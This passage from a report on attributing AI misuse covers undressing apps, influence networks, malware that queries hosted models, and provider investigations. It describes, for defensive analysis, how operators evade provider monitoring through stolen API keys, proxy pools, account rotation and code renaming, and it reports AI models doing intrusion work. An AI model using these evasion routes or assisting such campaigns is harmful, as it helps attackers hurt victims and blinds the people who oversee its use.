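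Some of these names nevertheless appear in a lawsuit that San Francisco's city attorney filed in August 2024 against the operators of a group of popular undressing sites. The defendants include Itai Tech and Sol Ecom, a Florida company that DrawNudes began to list during Bellingcat's investigation.

Meta's suit over CrushAI, a network of undressing apps, arose from the network's advertising. Meta announced in *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) that it was suing Joy Timeline HK Limited in Hong Kong, which it called "the entity behind CrushAI apps". Indicator, which had followed CrushAI for more than a year, had seen it use dozens of domains, hundreds of advertiser accounts and thousands of ads to get around Meta's moderation. A platform that sells the ads can count them more exactly than an outsider can. Meta's complaint put the number of CrushAI ads that broke its rules at more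 than 87,000, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Meta did not explain in its announcement how it connected Joy Timeline to the apps. It had an advantage over journalists because an advertising platform has records of who paid. But a hired marketing firm could have placed such ads, as Patane suspected in another case. That possibility matters less here than it would in a criminal trial, because Meta wanted to stop the company from advertising CrushAI on its platforms. For that, it mainly needed to link the company to the ads, regardless of who ran the servers that made the pictures.

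### Reused pages and code

The four services in the Bellingcat investigation had very similar layouts. Patane found 20 Facebook pages advertising ten domains with slightly different spellings, all of which led to sites with the same format and the same animations of two actresses undressing. Because the spellings are nearly identical, the most likely explanation is that one operator ran all ten domains and kept some as spares. If only the site designs had matched, different operators might simply have used the same template.

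Shared code is stronger evidence of a common operator when the sites run from a single installation. Anthropic reports such a case under the label GTG-54002. About 70 websites posed as independent local newsrooms in different countries, with invented journalists and matching accounts on X. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Whoever set them up registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran all the sites from one deployment, a single running copy of the software on a hosting platform. The deployment's identifier tied the sites to a single account.

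The sites published in coordination, which is stronger evidence of a common operator than their similar pages or shared hosting, since a web design firm might provide both to 70 customers. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Sorting them by political opinion would have misled an analyst, because the network rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences.

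Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. It doesn't give its evidence for this last step, which may depend on account records that outsiders cannot check. LKM was itself a supplier, and Anthropic believes it took whichever political side its customers paid for. Anthropic could not confirm who those customers were. The network's 318 articles on Congo typically supported the Congolese government, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

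Another operation in the same Anthropic report made some twenty variants of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. The makers had changed the class names, which label parts of a program, to defeat checks for similarity between the apps. New class names change a file's hash and hinder tools that compare the structure of the code. A coding model can do this renaming in minutes. Differences between two apps' code are therefore weak evidence that the apps have different operators, and an investigator would do better to compare their servers, payment accounts and behaviour.

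### A phishing kit with two kinds of trace

COINBAIT is a phishing kit that imitates a major cryptocurrency exchange to steal customers' passwords and recovery phrases. The case provides evidence about both an operator and a tool. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how Google Threat Intelligence Group analysts identified the kit in November 2025 and what they could conclude from each kind of evidence.

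Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that part of the COINBAIT activity overlaps with UNC5356, a financially motivated cluster known for phishing by text message and telephone. The group based this assessment on shared infrastructure, including domains that analysts had already attributed to UNC5356.

The evidence about the tool came from the kit's code, which contained a component called "lovableSupabase" and loaded images from lovable.app. Both point to Lovable, a service that builds websites from written instructions. The code also had the wordy log messages that analysts associate with AI-written programs. These traces show how somebody built the kit, but they hardly help to identify that person because Lovable is popular. They also do not identify the upstream model, since Lovable is built on top of models.

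The log messages could also help an analyst find more copies of COINBAIT. Many of them begin with the same odd prefix, a question mark followed by "Analytics:", and Google Threat Intelligence Group treats them as a fingerprint of this family of code. But the group also reports some evidence that the kit may be a service for several separate criminals, in which case a new copy could belong to any paying customer. This is presumably why the group attributed only "a portion" of the activity to UNC5356.

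### Leaks and the people behind Clothoff

Leaked internal records can help identify a service's operators. Ars Technica's *Nudify app’s plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show* (2025) reports that the German magazine Der Spiegel found a database, accidentally left open on the internet, that appeared to expose four central people behind Clothoff. A former employee said that all of Clothoff's staff worked in former Soviet countries. The internal messages that Der Spiegel reviewed were in Russian, and the site's email service was based in Russia.

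A common supplier explains this evidence much less well than it explains a shared server or template. The database might still list contractors as well as owners, and the language and email service narrow the search only to a very large region. A man who called himself Elias and claimed to speak for Clothoff denied knowing any of the four. His denial is weak evidence without proof of who he is, but an investigator would still want to confirm the names from a second source before publishing them.

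Der Spiegel also found evidence that Clothoff owned at least ten other undressing services, and the former employee said it had bought an entire network of them. Such purchases complicate the earlier findings about domains, because two services may have had different operators when one set of records was made and the same operator a year later. An investigator therefore has to attach a date to every link. A purchase is also a third possible explanation, besides a single founder and a white-label seller, for services that share some traces but not others.

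Identifying possible operators has not brought them to court. San Francisco tried and failed to serve Clothoff with its lawsuit. In New Jersey, a Yale Law School clinic has sued to make the owners delete images and shut the service down. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn* describes the difficulty of locating defendants behind an offshore company. The plaintiff's side believes that a brother and sister in Belarus run Clothoff, perhaps as part of a larger network. This is consistent with Der Spiegel's account of a workforce in former Soviet countries, but that account matches only the region and does not independently confirm that the siblings are involved.

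Clothoff was still in business more than a year after San Francisco sued. Its main domain received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator.

None of this work reveals which model makes Clothoff's pictures, because the request to the model happens on a server that outsiders cannot see.

### Malware that carries its own prompts and keys

Malware that queries an AI model while running on a victim's computer has to contain the address of the model's API, the interface through which software sends the model requests. It usually contains the prompts too, and often an API key. An analyst with a copy of the malware can read all of these without testing any output for a model fingerprint.

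HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group first observed in September 2025, works in four steps:

1. The program sends a fixed prompt to the API of Gemini, Google's model.
2. Gemini returns source code in the C# programming language.
3. The program compiles that code and runs it in memory, without saving it to disk.
4. The new code downloads and runs a further piece of malware.

The prompts contain no mention of an attack. One is a request for a short program that downloads a file and runs it. Gemini writes the code afresh on each run, so the code may differ between runs, and the code's hash is a poor indicator. The prompts inside the original program are a better indicator because they stay the same until the author edits them.

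HONESTCUE's link to Gemini is about as clear as such links get, but its operator is unknown. Google Threat Intelligence Group has not connected it to any existing cluster. The group suspects one person or a small team, because the samples differ by small successive changes and all came from a single account on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files against antivirus programs. A defender who had found several samples could also have uploaded them, but the gradual changes better fit a developer testing new versions. Google's description doesn't mention an API key embedded in the samples, though Gemini's API normally requires a key.

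The LameHug malware also had keys. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025 that attackers had emailed the program to government officials. It sent prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The model replied with Windows commands for collecting documents and information about the computer. CERT-UA attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. The model's name was in the code, but it had no bearing on the attribution because anyone can use Qwen. Any account records would be at Hugging Face, which handled the requests, rather than at Alibaba.

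*Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025), by the security firm SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, describes a search for files with embedded keys. Many providers' keys have a recognisable form. Anthropic's begin with a fixed prefix, and OpenAI's contain a string that encodes the company's name. SentinelLABS searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for these patterns and found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had carelessly left their keys inside, so an embedded key is not by itself a sign of malice.

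The researchers therefore also searched for prompts and used a language model to judge which ones looked malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, a program that asks OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. MalTerminal used an API address that OpenAI had retired in November 2023, which suggests that somebody wrote the program before then. SentinelLABS found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

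An embedded key identifies both a provider and an account, so it can connect a model with an operator better than any of the clues from undressing sites. A private key found in two malware samples would also link them, unless it is widely resold. LameHug's samples contained 284 different Hugging Face keys, so the program could keep working if the company cancelled some of them. The attackers could have opened those accounts themselves or collected keys other people had left exposed. Hugging Face can look up who registered each account, but the registered owner may be another victim.

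## What model providers can see in their own account records

A model provider that has kept its requests and replies can recognise its own model's output without a fingerprint or watermark. Anthropic compared text that Claude had written with what Russian state media published, and found an exact match in a post on Sputnik Africa's X account. The same kind of check can rule a model out. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that its models had not generated the articles on a suspect website, though other companies' models or people could still have written them.

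Account records are less conclusive about the operator, because someone still has to connect the account to a person, but they contain much that outsiders never see.

### What the records contain

The conversations are often the most revealing part of an account's records. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran, so the people behind three accounts in a case it labels GTG-34001 connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and registered with foreign phone numbers. Network and sign-up data alone might have led an investigator to the wrong countries. But the users repeatedly told Claude where they were, which state institutions they worked for and what their jobs were, and some of their documents had an institution's branding in the footer.

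Users also lie to models. In another case, someone posed as an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic judged that this person was associated with a Chinese manufacturer. A group writing software for armed drones claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry, which Anthropic could not verify. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to invent a respectable employer. An accidental disclosure, such as a letterhead the user forgot to remove, deserves more weight because the user has much less to gain from it.

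A provider also collects data that doesn't depend on what the user types, such as working hours, network addresses and payment details. Working hours suggest a time zone, and the language of the prompts suggests a region, but millions of people share both. A payment card used on two accounts would link them much more firmly. Anthropic publishes little about payments in its case studies, so outsiders can't tell how often it relies on payment data.

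Many operators keep standing instructions in a file that the model reads in every session. One person used such a file to give a Claude persona called "Deadshot" the same mission, a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, across hundreds of sessions. A private instruction file can link sessions much as a reused password can, although this one would be weaker evidence if its author had sold copies. The file also contained evidence about the sponsor, since it named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic links the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence.

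The provider may also see an operation before anyone else can. A social media company usually notices a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see the plan, the list of targets and the drafts. In June 2026 it banned an account used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The system was still at the pilot stage. Such early evidence shows what somebody intended, but people don't carry out all of their plans.

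### How separate accounts become one cluster

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the company's process in outline. Staff learn of suspicious activity from automated tools, partners or public sources, investigate it, and attribute it "where the evidence allows". The page doesn't explain how they group accounts, but the case studies suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Investigators begin with one account that a detection tool has flagged or an outsider has reported.
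2. They look in its conversations for traits that unrelated customers would rarely share, such as a private program or an unusual output format.
3. They search for other accounts with those traits, and compare network and registration data.
4. They look for an innocent or less direct explanation, such as a popular VPN or a template that several people bought.
5. They ask who runs the cluster and, separately, who benefits from it or pays for it.

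In a fairly clear example, Anthropic concluded that one person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to run a fake-news operation. A custom program called "fake_news_3.py" requested Bengali material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Many people ask for political headlines in Bengali, but strangers are very unlikely to use the same private script and batch sizes. Two friends might share the script, but if one account took over whenever another reached its limit, a single operator would be the more likely explanation. The content favoured the Awami League, a party then out of power, but Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for it.

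Anthropic can be more confident that accounts share an operator than about who that operator is. In GTG-14022, a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, it has high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, partly because they shared infrastructure. It has only medium confidence that this actor was a government contractor, and calls the contractor's connection to particular state bodies "likely".

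Shared infrastructure is sometimes much weaker evidence. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit, an address that carries traffic for a VPN company's customers, in two of the three operations it groups as GTG-14021. Many unrelated customers could use that exit. Anthropic seems to have grouped the three operations mainly because they did similar work for China's local security apparatus, and it describes the people behind them as an individual analyst, a police academic and a municipal bureau. A GTG label therefore doesn't always mean a common operator.

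Two Iranian units in GTG-34007 had a common customer. Anthropic found 16 accounts and two distinct ways of working, and reports that the units shared no code or personnel. But both were building tools for the same surveillance database, "Arman". Clustering by customer grouped accounts that clustering by method would have separated.

In GTG-84006, a campaign by supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic connected them through a shared AI agent, a common set of instructions and the movement's own version of a well-known protest slogan. It also found that at least four of the people involved worked for the movement's official media. Anthropic thinks the campaign was probably centrally directed but could not verify to what extent.

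### Four cases and four kinds of conclusion

The four cases below all come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, but Anthropic makes different kinds of claims about them. The grades cover only the evidence Anthropic has published for each claim. Its private evidence may be much better.

| Case | Anthropic's conclusion | What a reader can check | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014 | Several clusters are suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Aliases, Telegram group IDs, network addresses, places where stolen data went | Weak |
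| GTG-20006 | The activity is consistent with reporting on Midnight Blizzard | A handle, names of malware, indicators, Microsoft's account of the same method | Moderate |
| GTG-10007 | Two operators are students in Hunan, China | Almost nothing | Very weak |
| GTG-04001 | A Russian state-directed operation ran through a radio station in the Central African Republic | Named outlets and outside research | Fairly strong |

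ShinyHunters is a collective that steals companies' data and demands money to keep it private. Anthropic found several clusters doing this, each apparently with its own tools and workflows, and concluded from their similar approaches and objectives that they were part of the same operation. Those similarities are weak evidence of a link, because many criminals steal passwords, copy the customer database and send a ransom demand. Anthropic describes these steps as typical of opportunistic hackers. Evidence that the clusters had shared proceeds or discussed victims with each other would be much stronger. Anthropic published Telegram group IDs, but it doesn't say whether members of different clusters used the same groups.

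It gives much better evidence about one individual in GTG-50014, a French speaker with the aliases "MeowSHA", "frkoo" and "blazespider". frkoo used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys, and carelessly exposed one server's address. Another investigator could use these details to recognise frkoo elsewhere, but they don't connect frkoo to ShinyHunters.

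Anthropic is more cautious about GTG-20006, whose attribution it calls "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard. That means only that the evidence doesn't contradict the hypothesis. One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz". The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. But APT28, the military intelligence group that CERT-UA suspected of sending LameHug, also spies on Ukrainian officials, so the choice of targets is better evidence that Russia was responsible than that a particular Russian agency was.

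Readers can compare some of the technical evidence with other companies' findings. The group broke into at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers to try to infect their phones and laptops. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic also names the group's malware and publishes indicators, but it doesn't explain which of these traces led it to identify the group as Midnight Blizzard.

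Anthropic identified two of the operators in GTG-10007 as undergraduates in a computer and communication engineering school at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it knew this, though a user might well reveal such details while asking a model for help with a job application. It leaves out the names of the students and their university, which is sensible because a mistake could harm a private person. It also publishes no indicator list for the group, so readers have to take the identification on trust.

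Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation but names no sponsor. The operators probed foreign governments' networks and collected foreign military documents, which would suit a state customer. But they concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign espionage programme. They may have been contractors, or students building skills and a private stock of exploits to impress employers. Identifying the individual operators doesn't establish whether they had a sponsor.

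GTG-04001 has the best outside support of the four. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, gave Anthropic a tip that led to an account in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The account's Russian-speaking user produced daily material for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo, which the project had already reported that Wagner created and funded. The user also had Claude draft staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic concluded that the user was the local media coordinator for Politology, Wagner's influence branch, and credits outside researchers with independently confirming the identities of those involved.

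The two sources are not completely independent, because Anthropic knew where to look from the tip. But the researchers couldn't read the account's conversations, which might have contradicted their findings. Agreement between field research and account records is much stronger evidence than agreement between two reports based on the same records. The contents of one account in Bangui could hardly prove the further claim that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken control of Politology in late 2023, which rests on a separate assessment.

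### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's report of August 2026 concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel with a website that ranked countries by "sovereignty". OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute and judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. On the US intelligence scale, "very likely" means a probability of 80–95%, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses that scale. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic signs that they were Russian.

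Readers can check much of this case because OpenAI reproduces posts and links to pages. It examined 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on the site called Germany's former governing coalition the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the text was probably a machine translation. This narrows down the author's language but not the country. Most of the evidence for Russia is in the account records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

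OpenAI named the institute but did not claim to know who ran it. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* found that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had ever heard of it. This confirms that the list of experts was misleading, but the council relied on OpenAI for the evidence of Russian logins. OpenAI had been similarly careful in a February 2026 case it called "Fish Food". Kohanets's *OpenAI Disrupts Russia-Linked ChatGPT Misuse* reports that OpenAI tied a set of accounts to Rybar, a Russian media project, but described only some of the activity as likely to have come from Russia.

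Google has a wider view because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its May 2026 report on Mandiant's cases, activity on Gemini and its own research. CyberInsider describes a similar mix of sources for the September edition. In one case from that edition, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and ready-made agent instructions. An incident responder may be able to recover such instructions from the victim's servers even if another company runs the chatbot. By November, the group's report explicitly covered misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

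Google's reports are the closest of the three to ordinary threat intelligence. In the COINBAIT case, Google used a neutral label for the cluster, expressed high confidence about only part of the activity, and published a trace that other defenders could search for. Anthropic states a confidence level in only some cases.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. It stated as fact that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but the 13-page document contains no argument for this and no indicators. Critics attacked Anthropic for publishing too little.

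Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. A specialist known as djnn listed what such a report would normally contain, including domains, file hashes, tool names and the addresses that sent phishing emails. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes djnn as saying the paper "smells like bullshit". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failures.

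Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. BleepingComputer reported, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

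Klein also gave reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence that he couldn't reveal.

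These reasons differ greatly in strength. Office hours suggest a salaried job, but they don't single out China, because Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share its time zone. The holiday is a little more specific, though a single quiet day may be a coincidence. The infrastructure could be strong evidence if few other people had access to it, but outsiders can't assess that. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would more naturally use a private model, where an American company couldn't watch it. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted Washington to notice. Her point makes the choice of Claude harder to explain, but it isn't evidence that someone else was responsible.

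The critics wanted indicators for two purposes, to help defenders find the same intruder in a network and to let sceptics test the claim about China. File hashes would have helped little with either, because GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source tools that anyone can download. Network addresses would have been more useful, since another security company could have compared them with those used by Chinese groups it already tracked. Anthropic's private sharing may have allowed this comparison, but no partner's findings accompany the report.

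The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) nevertheless repeated the attribution, citing Anthropic, in a letter asking the company to testify. Graham (2025), the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, called the campaign "CCP-sponsored", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, in the disclosure form for his testimony. The report, the letter and the form all rest on Anthropic's judgement, so they count as one piece of evidence.

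In a September 2026 report, Anthropic referred back to the campaign as the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group. It didn't explain the softer wording, which may be loose drafting. The report lists indicators for many of its new cases, so Anthropic's practice has changed since GTG-1002. For the dating-app fraud, the report includes domains, a network address and app package names, while Anthropic shared the details specific to app stores privately with Apple and Google. For GTG-50014, it includes addresses the attackers connected from.

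Even a good list is more useful for linking incidents than for identifying who is behind them. A telecoms company that finds one of those addresses in its logs can infer that it may have met the same intruder, but it can't test whether that intruder belongs to ShinyHunters. Some of the lists for surveillance cases consist largely of profiles, targets and typical phrases, which are harder to match than an address and which unrelated people could more easily have in common.

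### What a provider cannot see

A provider usually sees only the work an operator does with that provider's model. The Bangladeshi operator asked Claude to write image prompts and probably used them in another company's model. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, a smaller model for suggested replies and an image editor for profile photos. A Chinese developer of electronic-warfare software ran a private model alongside Claude. In such cases, a provider may mistake a supporting task for the main part of the operation, or see two customers where another provider would see one.

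OpenAI's records in the Burke Institute case covered promotional posts, German-language posts for one Telegram channel, logos for a dozen channels and requests for summaries of what those channels were publishing. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, so the company had to study them using public information. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that it loses visibility into influence operations once they go live. It knew its model had been used to produce the Bangladeshi material and found matching videos on several platforms, but couldn't identify which channels had published the full output.

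Some records don't exist because providers offer certain business customers "zero data retention", which means they don't keep the content of requests. In one of Anthropic's biological research cases, a platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. Stolen keys cause a different problem, because the registered owner of an account may not know that somebody else is using it.

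The provider also judges its own evidence. Unit 42's review board has the same weakness, but its analysts can often work from malware and addresses that rivals also hold, while only the provider has the conversations. The provider can have reasons to exaggerate, since a dramatic case advertises its model's power and its investigators' skill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using the GTG-1002 report to frighten people into regulating open models. The conflict of interest is more direct when Anthropic accuses named competitors of training their models on Claude's answers. But misuse also embarrasses the company whose model made it possible, so the incentives don't all favour exaggeration.

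### When somebody else has evidence

Other organisations' evidence can reduce these problems. OpenAI told Anthropic that somebody it had banned appeared to be active again, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing political posts in Kenya in batches of exactly 50. The user had applied the same template, word for word, to advertisements for shops under the name "Elkins Marketer". Two companies had seen signs of the same activity, which supports the view that it was a real campaign. Neither the tip nor the account revealed the person's real identity or the organisation behind the work.

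Anthropic linked the system for profiling Iranian and Gulf users to a specific company, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T product from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The features in the brochure closely matched what the Claude user was building. The brochure is useful corroboration because it is older than the account and came from an unrelated leak. But a competitor could have copied S2T's design, so the account's own links to the company still matter.

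Anthropic's 2026 report describes several such confirmations but no case in which another company's evidence led it to change an attribution. Its attributions may have been right, or its partners may have seen too little of the evidence to object. Companies also have little reason to publicise their mistakes. In a fairer test, a second provider would receive the indicators without the suspected name and reach its own conclusion before the two providers compared answers.

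## How stolen keys, resellers and hidden relays mislead investigators

A provider's account records directly identify an operator only if the operator opened the account. People who misuse AI models often use a stolen key or a reseller, so the name on the account may belong to a victim or a middleman. Some services also pass requests to a model their customers didn't ask for, which makes the upstream model harder to identify.

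### Where stolen keys come from

According to Anthropic, fraudulent resellers most often get stolen access through keys that paying customers have exposed by accident. Developers leave keys in public code, phone apps, websites and software containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). Thieves scan these places automatically and test any keys they find. Other thieves use malware. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that some password-stealing programs now look for the configuration files of AI coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text.

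One API and New API, intermediary programs that let users reach several AI models through one interface, are popular in countries that censor the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers also regularly steal keys from these programs by exploiting known weaknesses such as default passwords. A key may therefore change hands several times before anyone uses it in a crime. Often the thief sells it to a broker, who supplies a reseller. The reseller adds it to a pool and replaces it once its allowance runs out.

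Demand for stolen AI accounts is growing. Their average price more than doubled in 2026, according to Mitchell's account of Google's findings. But some resold access isn't stolen. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that obtained cheap access by exploiting free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business gave to new accounts. In such a case, Amazon is likely to hold the account records, which would describe the reseller rather than its customers. Poison Claude's operator could see every customer's prompts, so the reseller's logs may be the best way to tell the customers apart. Police who seize a reseller's server might learn more from it than from the model provider.

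This trade cut the chance of a common operator from 83% to 9% in the earlier example of two undressing sites with the same API key.

### Why the key's owner is the first suspect

Anyone who steals a key gets free use of the model, something to resell, and cover, because the provider's records attribute the activity to the key's lawful owner. The clearest example is GTG-50029, Anthropic's label for a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. It worked roughly like this:

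1. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public software containers for exposed API keys and checked which ones still worked.
2. A proxy program on the hacktivist's side spread requests over the working keys.
3. Each key's owner also kept using it, so the hacktivist's requests arrived mixed with legitimate ones.
4. Claude helped to find and exploit weaknesses in the targets' systems, and to build a search engine for the stolen data.

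The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The search engine, "fafsearch", let visitors search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

Suppose one of the keys belonged to a furniture shop whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries. An investigator who asked the provider for the account holder's name would get the shop's. If the hacktivist used twenty keys, the investigator might also see twenty small operations instead of one large one. The content of the requests is a better guide. If the same key is used to ask about deliveries and about breaking into a party's website, the requests probably have different authors. Fafsearch was a private tool, so requests about it under several keys probably have the same author. Anthropic doesn't say which clues it used to connect the keys.

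Other attackers have switched keys mid-operation. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters took a victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, tricked an AI company's testing system into exposing its keys, then used them to keep attacking that company and others. An analyst who grouped this activity by account would put the victim in the attacker's cluster.

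Network addresses can sometimes clear the owner, because a thief often connects from somewhere the owner never does. But they don't help if the attacker is already inside the owner's network. In the credential-theft campaign that Google described in September, the traffic came from the victim's own addresses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Mitchell describes another intruder who used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there. In such a case, both the address and the account can belong to the victim.

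An account owner who is responsible for the abuse could also claim that somebody stole the key. The investigator should look for independent evidence of a leak, such as a dated copy of the public file that contained the key. Even a proven leak shows only that other people could have used the key.

### One pool, several customers

Resellers and attackers can build a pool of accounts with free software. Google found that UNC5673, a cluster linked to China, used a public program called Claude-Relay-Service to combine several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. UNC6201, also linked to China, tried to use a public script that opens premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. As with other public tools, the use of the same relay program in two campaigns is weak evidence that they are connected. A pool like UNC5673's also lets a single operator spread work over three companies' models.

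Just Security describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and deliberately mixed one customer's traffic with unrelated requests. Whenever Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

The customer in that case was using Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from distilling Claude without permission and doesn't offer Claude in China. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude through proxy services, stolen keys and fraudulent accounts. The largest campaign was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

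Anthropic says Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections routed through ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two of Alibaba's competitors, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

An analyst who treated the pool as one operator would have merged three rival companies. Treating each pool as a separate operator would have counted Alibaba twice when it changed pools. Because the pool was shared, Anthropic must have separated Alibaba's requests from everyone else's to arrive at the figure of 151 million, but it doesn't explain how.

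### From a proxy account to a named company

Anthropic says it uses metadata and irregular activity to identify accounts that belong to a proxy network. It then tries to attribute the activity to a specific organisation so that it can act against the whole campaign instead of banning accounts one by one.

Some details reported in the case studies may have helped with the second step. Alibaba's distillation requests all contained the same fixed prompt, which could separate them from other customers' requests in the pool. Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models. Requests like these may reveal a good deal about the sender's employer, which a fixed prompt doesn't identify. Anthropic also describes employees of Zhipu, another of the seven, choosing between American models based on how weak they thought the safeguards were.

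Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions to specific labs, but it doesn't publish the account details, network addresses, payment records or traces it used to link each stream of requests to a company. It also gives no error rate for its method. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since the accused companies could use the details to hide better, but it prevents outsiders from checking those links, the most important step in the attribution.

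Anthropic alleges that MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious links to it to set up a proxy service and collect conversations for training. As evidence of this purpose, Anthropic points out that the service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. This is weak evidence because an independent reseller might do the same, since customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and need a middleman only for American ones. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it established that MiniMax owned the shell company. Company records or payments could settle who owned it.

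### When the label names the wrong model

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to what it said was Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, which Anthropic doesn't name. The group's software also stole customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Its members spoke Russian and Ukrainian, and one used the alias "kl1zy".

An investigator who trusted the label would ask Anthropic for records of requests it never received. If a stranger bought a customer's stolen Anthropic login and the account later showed suspicious activity, the investigator might wrongly take this as confirmation that the service ran on Claude.

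Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' Kimi requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The average was fewer than six relayed requests per account per day, a volume that could also come from an ordinary customer.

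Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding.

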